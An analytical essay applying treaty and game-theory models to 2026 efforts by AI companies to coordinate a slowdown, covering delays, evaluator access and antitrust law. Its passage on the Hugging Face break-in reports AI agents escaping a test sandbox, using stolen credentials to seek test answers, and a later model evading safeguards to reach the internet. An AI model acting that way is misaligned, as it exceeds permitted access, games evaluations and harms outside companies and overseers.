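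Substitutes also helped. American companies led the search for alternatives to CFCs, and a company with an alternative to sell can profit from a ban, because customers have little reason to switch while the old product is cheap. In 1988, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

### Why self-enforcing treaties tend to be small

No court can force a country to join a treaty or stay in one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett therefore asks how much a treaty can achieve without an outside enforcer. In his model, members choose what is best for the group, each outsider chooses what is best for itself, and any country can join or leave.

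The participation condition is that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If S(k) is what each member earns when the treaty has k members, and N(k) is what each outsider earns, a treaty of size k is stable when

S(k) ≥ N(k − 1) and N(k) ≥ S(k + 1)

*The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an example with ten identical countries. Each country's pollution cuts benefit all ten equally, but that country alone bears the cost, which rises faster the more it cuts.

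| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When the treaty has three members, each earns 4,600 and would earn the same after leaving, so none has a reason to leave. A fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining but earns 6,200 outside. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves only 12% of the possible gain.

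*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simpler model to show why treaties stay small when cooperation would bring the largest gains. Suppose each of 150 countries can make a cut that costs it 149 and brings all 150 countries a benefit of 1 each. The countries that make the cuts come out ahead only if all 150 do. If one pulled out, the rest would have no reason to continue, so every country stays in, but each gains only 1 overall.

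Now suppose the cut costs only 49. Full cooperation would bring each country a gain of 101, but a group of 50 already gains by making the cuts. The other 100 stay out because they can count on that group to go ahead without them. The threat to abandon the treaty keeps countries in only if the remaining members would carry it out, and it becomes less believable the more those members gain from their own cuts.

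This problem disappears when there are only two countries. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither will cooperate alone, so each knows that leaving the agreement would end it. In Barrett's model, they can therefore cooperate fully whenever both care enough about the future or reliably keep the treaties they sign. This result is more encouraging for a deal between the United States and China than for one among 150 countries.

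### How trade restrictions brought in the rest

Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol. Barrett reconciles this with his model by arguing that every industrial country wanted to ban the chemicals whatever the others did, so the extra gain from acting together was small. Swanson and Mason disagree in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (2002). They compare the emissions implied by cooperation with those implied by each country acting alone, and conclude that the treaty had a real effect.

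Barrett thinks the hard part was persuading poorer countries to join and stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the treaty limited production and restricted trade. Members could not trade freely in CFCs with countries that had not joined. From 1990, richer members also paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes.

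In the example with ten countries, suppose that treaty members stop trading with outsiders, and that each country loses 1,500 for every trading partner it gives up. A country then gains by joining only if at least seven of the other nine have already joined. Once seven are in, the remaining three gain by joining too, and no member of the full treaty gains by leaving. With five or six others in, the restrictions make joining more attractive, but not enough for a country to gain by it. With four or fewer, they make joining less attractive, because a member then gives up more trading partners than an outsider does.

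Trade restrictions can turn a free-rider problem into a stag hunt, in which countries need to know that enough others will take part. The Montreal Protocol also helped provide that assurance by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. By the time Sunstein wrote, it had 183 members, and global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

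### Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States and the Soviet Union had no regulator above them and much less reason to trust each other than companies did. Both wanted to avoid nuclear war, but each feared that the other would exploit its restraint. In October 1962, a confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba brought them close to war. Within a year, they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and agreed with Britain to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

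The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain left underground tests out of their 1963 nuclear test ban, partly because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The ban therefore covered mainly tests that each side could detect from a distance.

The crisis did not end the build-up of missiles. The United States was far ahead in long-range nuclear weapons in 1962, and a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind. Soviet leaders chose to catch up instead. The two sides agreed to cap their missile launchers and strictly limit missile defences only in 1972, when they were roughly level. In some models of AI races, a close race is the most dangerous because a small advantage decides who wins. With nuclear weapons, a small advantage is worth little as long as the other side can still retaliate, and parity made it easier to find a cap that both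 sides could accept.

The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on limits on missile launchers in 1972 because each could count the other's silos by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries fitted more warheads to their missiles, and their arsenals kept growing into the 1980s. A limit on something easy to count can push rivals to compete over something harder to count. An agreement that capped the size of AI training runs, for example, might lead companies to seek the same progress through better algorithms.

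From 1987, each country also let the other carry out inspections on its territory, which allowed them to agree on deeper cuts. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. No outside body enforced it. Each side kept to the limits because the other could leave and build more weapons, and because cheating offered little. A hundred hidden warheads would have added about 6% to an arsenal, not nearly enough to disarm the other side.

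Inspections under New START stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to them for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension, and Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

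Rivals can sometimes keep up this kind of restraint without a treaty. But without inspections or data exchanges, each side is more likely to mistake an innocent change for cheating. The United States also wants any new treaty to include China, whose arsenal is growing quickly. Agreeing on parity is much harder among three rivals, since each may want enough weapons to match the other two combined.

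### Where AI differs

AI changes much faster than these technologies did. The nuclear utilities took nine months to found INPO, the chemical industry took almost five years after Bhopal to adopt Responsible Care, and the ozone treaty came 13 years after the first scientific warning. The first limits on missiles came almost ten years after the Cuban crisis. Leading AI companies replace their best models within months. An inspector could use much the same reactor checklist from one year to the next, but a safety test for AI may be out of date before the companies have agreed on it.

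There are few leading AI developers, most of them in just two countries, which makes an agreement easier. But one reckless AI developer could cause the disaster by itself, whereas an outsider in Barrett's example only fails to add its own cuts. More developers will be able to cause such a disaster as computing power gets cheaper. AI companies also compete fiercely for customers, unlike the utilities.

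Cheating on an AI agreement would be harder to detect than cheating on the CFC ban. In 2018, scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Training an AI model leaves no such trace, so inspectors would probably have to go inside data centres, as INPO's inspectors do at power plants. INPO could borrow inspectors from other utilities because they were not competing for the same customers. An AI company would be much less willing to admit a rival's engineers, so independent inspectors look more practical.

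A fatal AI accident may happen without a useful warning first. Three Mile Island frightened the nuclear industry without killing anyone, and the Cuban missile crisis ended without a war. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, could serve as a similar warning. But the utilities acted partly because a regulator could close their plants. The United States has no regulator with comparable power over AI models, so a company might expect a rival's accident to bring it new customers rather than a shutdown.

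If the first major accident is one that humanity can't recover from, rivals have to act on a forecast. Governments did that with CFCs, since most of the cancers they wanted to prevent were decades away. Officials trusted the projections enough to estimate deaths from them, and there were substitutes that did the same job as CFCs. Estimates of the danger from AI vary far more, and, as in the laboratory games where cooperation collapsed, nobody knows where the danger begins. The closest equivalent to a substitute would be AI that is just as useful and reliably stays under human control, which alignment researchers don't yet know how to build.

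## What AI companies have said and done

AI companies have called for joint restraint for years, and in 2026 two of them also held back some of their own work. Calling for restraint requires almost no sacrifice, and even a company that plans to keep racing gains if its rivals listen. Giving up money, time or position is better evidence of what a company wants, although the company may do so for reasons that have little to do with cooperation.

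### Early promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusually strong promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that put safety first and came close to building AGI. A company that expects to join the winner loses little when a rival wins. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this is a case of low enmity, which gives companies less reason to skimp on safety. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, so other labs could not count on its help.

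In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab did so. Two months later, OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the leading projects could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. That July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Even firms that would refuse any limit on speed can agree to such joint work, because it doesn't slow them down.

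### Willing to stop if the others would

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said they would prefer a slowdown if their competitors joined it. If they meant that they would keep to a joint slowdown, they were describing a stag hunt. But they could sincerely have said the same in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company prefers a joint slowdown to a race but does best by racing while the others slow down. Such remarks rule out only a game in which the companies prefer a race to a joint slowdown.

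In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* similarly concludes that a firm doesn't reduce the danger by slowing down alone when a rival is equally advanced. A company may also drop a pledge because it expects to have to act on it soon.

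Anthropic did give something up in the same months by holding back its Mythos model, which could find and exploit hidden security flaws, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is otherwise scathing about Anthropic. Holding Mythos back was also in Anthropic's interest, because the company would have taken much of the blame if criminals had used it. And a company can keep using a withheld model in its own research, so it may lose more revenue than progress.

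On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then, Claude models were writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. OpenAI had been testing how well two models, the new GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could exploit software flaws. The agents broke out of the closed test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen credentials to look for the test's answers in Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained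 the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. Altman said the break-in had also forced the company to pause training. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

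These steps slowed OpenAI down, but they don't show that it was willing to cooperate. A firm that has just had an accident learns that it is more likely to cause another than it thought, and it would bear part of the damage. That is enough reason to slow down, regardless of what its rivals do. OpenAI may also have had little choice. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident might have reached the "critical" level of risk, at which OpenAI's own policy requires it to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed that the incident reached that level.

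A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading Western labs published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. A copy of the list from the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the statement, later put the total at about 1,337 in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*.

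The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but they agreed on little beyond the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes from their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought planning was better than panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the tools themselves before the government stepped in.

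The signatories wrote that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but a stag hunt creates the same pressure on any firm that expects the others to race. The difference matters for the tools the signatories requested, because monitoring alone may be enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Four company heads in one day

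On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that he thought a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

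His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to that step at once.

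Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that other AI CEOs responded to the essay within hours. It appeared at 10 a.m., Elon Musk endorsed it an hour later, and Altman endorsed it at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Hassabis said its direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised to let in outside evaluators.

Musk's support came with a large reservation. He thought research was unlikely to slow down but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Such secrecy could make cooperation harder, because rivals can see less of a company's progress when it keeps its best models to itself.

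Amodei's case for pacing partly matches the theoretical model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's AI models are far more useful to study, so alignment research can achieve more in the same amount of time. In the paper's model, this more productive research makes pacing easier, but the acceleration that worries Amodei can make it harder.

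He wrote that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He also warned that if democratic countries slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In November, he said that lead was rarely more than six to 12 months. Western companies therefore can't gain two years unless China also slows down or their lead grows.

OpenAI endorsed the essay and, that month, also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal model had got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The pause, like the steps OpenAI took in July, followed a failure at OpenAI itself. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.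 That may be true, but a company can have many reasons to put off a share sale.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. A leader may want to preserve its lead, and a company seeking investors may want to look responsible. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large enough lead is itself a reason to pause.

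But Musk also supported the essay, and his company was behind. A company that is behind also gains if the leader slows down. Each of the four could therefore support a general slowdown out of self-interest, even if none of them would stick to one.

The companies also had a political motive. The midterm elections were 51 days away, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a ban on the most advanced AI, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned three days earlier over the technology's dangers. Berkowitz suggests that publicly backing safety may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The chemical industry adopted Responsible Care under similar pressure.

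Anthropic described this motive in the filing for its share sale in October. It warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, even if Anthropic's own models caused no harm. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the passage. Nuclear utilities were in the same position after Three Mile Island. A company with this fear wants its rivals to avoid scandals, but not necessarily every danger.

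On the evening the essay was published, David Sacks, a former Trump official, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic were sincere, they should slow down without waiting for the government. Three of the labs have held talks about coordinating, though it is unclear how much competition law allows them to agree on.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). This is the step that best fits the models in which cooperation depends on seeing what a rival is doing. It is also risky for Anthropic, because evaluators may find something embarrassing or leak trade secrets.

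Researchers from METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They reported that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a commentary on Amodei's November essay, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

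Openness about capabilities can backfire, as it sometimes does in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. A rival that learns from METR that Anthropic's progress has doubled has a new reason to hurry. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting only whether a company keeps its safety promises, but governments and the public would then learn less about how fast AI is advancing.

### New models after September

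The calls for restraint did not interrupt the companies' releases.

| Date in 2026 | Steps towards restraint | Releases and share sale |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Anthropic discloses a training delay to investors | |
| By late October | | Google releases Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
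| By 17 November | | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 19 November | | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the delay publicly; Altman and Brockman propose a limit on superintelligence | |

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months' progress. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score within days.

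The releases don't prove that the companies broke their word. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and the companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September. But a company that wanted to give up as little as possible could have behaved the same way. If the companies are slowing down, the effect should appear in their 2027 models.

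### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from vast amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and protection for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January.

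Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. But it continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch's index, scores rise about 1.6 points in six weeks, a third of the gain that Fable 5.2 had just made. Six weeks would also use up between a tenth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China.

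In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader slows down first in the hope that its rival will slow down too. Anthropic's delay resembles that move, but Anthropic will resume when it is satisfied with its own safety work, whatever OpenAI and Google do. The delay therefore gives them no extra reason to slow down.

A commercial motive could explain much of it. A company about to spend a fortune on a model has good reason to secure it against theft first. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in October that its reason was protection against theft. The staff transfers fit this explanation less well, since many of those people now work on alignment and monitoring.

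In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's limited restraint. The commenter supposed, for illustration, that Anthropic sees an 80% chance of things going well if it gets there first and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet, but slowing everyone down would be a good one. The argument depends on a company being right that it is safer than its rivals, and every company can believe that about itself.

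### The 14-day rule

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Alignment and security research can start immediately. He wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, because he thinks AI may soon be able to design its own successor without human help.

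Anthropic's releases of 22 September and 9 November were about seven weeks apart. If the company finishes frontier models that often, a 14-day wait would leave its capability researchers using an older model roughly 30% of the time. A wait of 60 to 90 days is longer than the gap between models, so they would always be one or two models behind.

The 14-day rule is closer than the delay to the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, because it slows a company for as long as it stays in force. It also targets the use of unreleased models inside the company, which rivals find hardest to see. But a voluntary rule does little to reassure rivals. Anthropic decides which work counts as capability research and which as safety research, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei doesn't say who, if anyone, will check that the company waits.

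### Can outsiders believe the delay?

The main objection in Tech Trenches' post is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause.

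In a filing of 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed a new model's pretraining by more than a month, and that such measures could slow it down relative to competitors. A false statement in such a document can lead to lawsuits, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay outright. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. But the filing doesn't show how long the company would have waited anyway for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

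Tech Trenches also objects to the timing. Anthropic disclosed the delay as a risk before its share sale, which raised $81 billion, then presented the delay as leadership 11 days after trading began. Tech Trenches sees this as telling each audience what suited the company. However, investors knew about the delay when they bought the shares, so Anthropic did not hide the risk from them.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay. The delay was not much of a sacrifice if investors rewarded it, but the rise is weak evidence that they did. The index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Anthropic also had critics to answer. Less than two weeks before the essay, a coalition organized by the Center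 for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, partly because of the pledge it dropped in February.

Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and says this is why he wants a law. Anthropic's lobbying is therefore a useful check on his sincerity. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would let the government halt a model only by going to court and showing an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, but Anthropic said it would revise that part.

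Amodei's call for a legal waiting period does better than the draft bill on Matthew Barnett's test of whether labs lobby to slow everybody down. A waiting period would also suit Anthropic commercially, because a company with $81 billion in new money can bear the cost more easily than a small lab trying to catch up.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Later on 30 November, Altman and Brockman published their own essay, "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, which society could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They also proposed requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

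The second proposal is close to the pacing model, in which the frontier may advance only as fast as safety does. Its limit is more like the stopping point in *Racing to Ruin*, except that it would be agreed on and could move. But Altman and Brockman don't specify a figure, a date or a means of enforcement, so the proposal doesn't yet require OpenAI to give anything up.

They wrote that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that they wanted shared standards so that more cautious companies would not fall behind. A company would ask for such standards in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

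OpenAI did commit to publishing its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. It hopes perplexity, together with other tests, can help define the thresholds. But perplexity mainly measures what a model learns in pretraining. A limit based on it could push companies to seek more of their progress from later stages of training, much as the 1972 limit on missile launchers left the superpowers free to add warheads. Publishing the figures also lets rivals see how close the race is, which may not reassure them.

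### A joint warning about cryptography

On 5 December, the two companies disclosed in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. Both also brought forward to the first half of 2027 their own move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect.

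Anthropic and OpenAI's silence about their methods comes closest to the game called Harmony, in which restraint is best whatever the other side does. Publishing the methods would help criminals attack systems that both companies depend on, and it would win neither company many customers. They lose some scientific credit by staying silent, but their research doesn't slow down. The US government may also have wanted them to stay silent. Since the two companies found the weaknesses independently, a third could soon do the same, and they cannot guarantee that it would stay silent too.

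## Competition law and the suspicion of a cartel

AI companies could also want a joint slowdown for profit rather than safety. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year before development costs, and each plans to spend $4 billion on a new model, mainly to stop its customers leaving for the other. If both release one, neither gains customers and each keeps $6 billion. If they agree not to build them, each keeps $10 billion, and their customers go without better AI.

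Each company may still be tempted to break the agreement and take the other's customers, so this can be a prisoner's dilemma too. But here the public benefits when the companies fail to cooperate. One purpose of competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is to prevent this kind of cooperation.

Companies can agree to the same slowdown terms out of fear or for profit. In an example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms that face no danger prefer to race, because racing is worth 0.5 times their current rate of profit and pacing only 0.4. But if racing cost them more than an extra 20% of their profits, they would prefer to pace together even with nothing to fear. Some real AI companies spend so much on racing that they lose money. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece, puts OpenAI's expected loss for the year at about $14 billion. A company's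 wish for a joint slowdown therefore doesn't prove that it is afraid of AI.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight explains that courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets, rig bids or limit output are illegal in themselves (per se), so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that they harmed competition. Courts judge other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

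A plain agreement between companies to develop AI more slowly resembles an agreement to limit output. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks that if a court classed it as one, the companies probably couldn't defend it on safety grounds. Companies face less legal risk if they fund safety research together and each choose their own pace of development.

In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court answered that judges may ask whether a restraint helps or harms competition, but not whether competition itself is good. This makes the rule of reason less useful to AI companies than it sounds, because the main benefit of a pause would be a lower chance of catastrophe, which isn't a benefit to competition.

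The law therefore leaves companies freest to cooperate on safety research, where cooperation is already easiest. According to an article in Lawfare, a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but it is also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

Section 1 covers only agreements. A company may slow down by itself, even in the hope that a rival will follow, and courts don't infer a conspiracy merely because competitors behave alike. In *Racing to Ruin*, some firms stop simply because they see each other stop, which would probably be legal. But rivals who need to settle who goes first or what counts as stopping have to talk, and those talks could turn lawful parallel behaviour into an illegal agreement.

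### Routes short of an exemption

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal competition law. In 2014 they issued a joint statement on cybersecurity, which Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats as a model for AI. Companies that exchange technical information about attacks and defences are unlikely to break the law, as long as they leave out prices, output, customers, costs and business plans. Warnings about flaws in AI models would fit this pattern fairly well, but talks about release dates or the pace of development would not.

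Companies have several ways to get more certainty without a new law:

| Route | What it offers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | a general description of what the agencies consider lawful | states and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | an agency's view of one specific plan | the same, and the answer may come late |
| Standards body | a forum for agreeing on safety tests | members may write the tests to shut out competitors |
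| Research venture that notifies the government | the rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | agreements to limit members' other research |

Companies can use standards bodies to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association to keep a plastic alternative out of its electrical code. Joint research carries risks too. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on exhaust pollution to delay the equipment that would have reduced it, and the carmakers settled without admitting this. AI companies that share all their safety research might likewise end up doing less of it, because none could gain customers by being safer than the rest.

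Agencies can also withdraw their guidance, as they did in December 2024 with their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. AI may also change faster than agencies can review a proposed agreement. The Lawfare article cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If officials took a year to review a pacing agreement, that length would, at that rate, grow about eightfold before the companies could safely sign.

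### The dispute over a waiver

Anthropic had already asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination (*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was open to new approaches but said his team was watching for unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In July, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for AI labs that share information about threats (Mills, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Senators also tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

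Amodei's September essay brought the issue to wider attention. He wrote that the government didn't need to join the companies' talks, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping each other with safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

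The two companies may disagree less than it seems. Lehane was defending talks about safety, which competition law already allows within limits. Amodei also wants limits on the rate of progress, which are much harder to defend in court and might not be covered by a waiver for conversations.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning building protection against competitors. He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic.

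Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more open. On 17 September, he said the administration was considering an update to the cybersecurity guidance and that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. None had asked for one. This casts doubt on the idea that legal uncertainty held the labs back, although a company may not want to describe a possible violation to the people who would prosecute it.

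Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would go well beyond a waiver for conversations. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would limit the speed of AI development. This would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies obeying a legal speed limit wouldn't have to agree on one among themselves. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors.

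### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes AI subscriptions less valuable. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for an injunction and triple damages.

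Most cartel cases depend on finding out what competitors said in secret, but *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs in this case rely on the company heads' public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' support as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

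According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down but want each company to be accountable for its own conduct. In their view, the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

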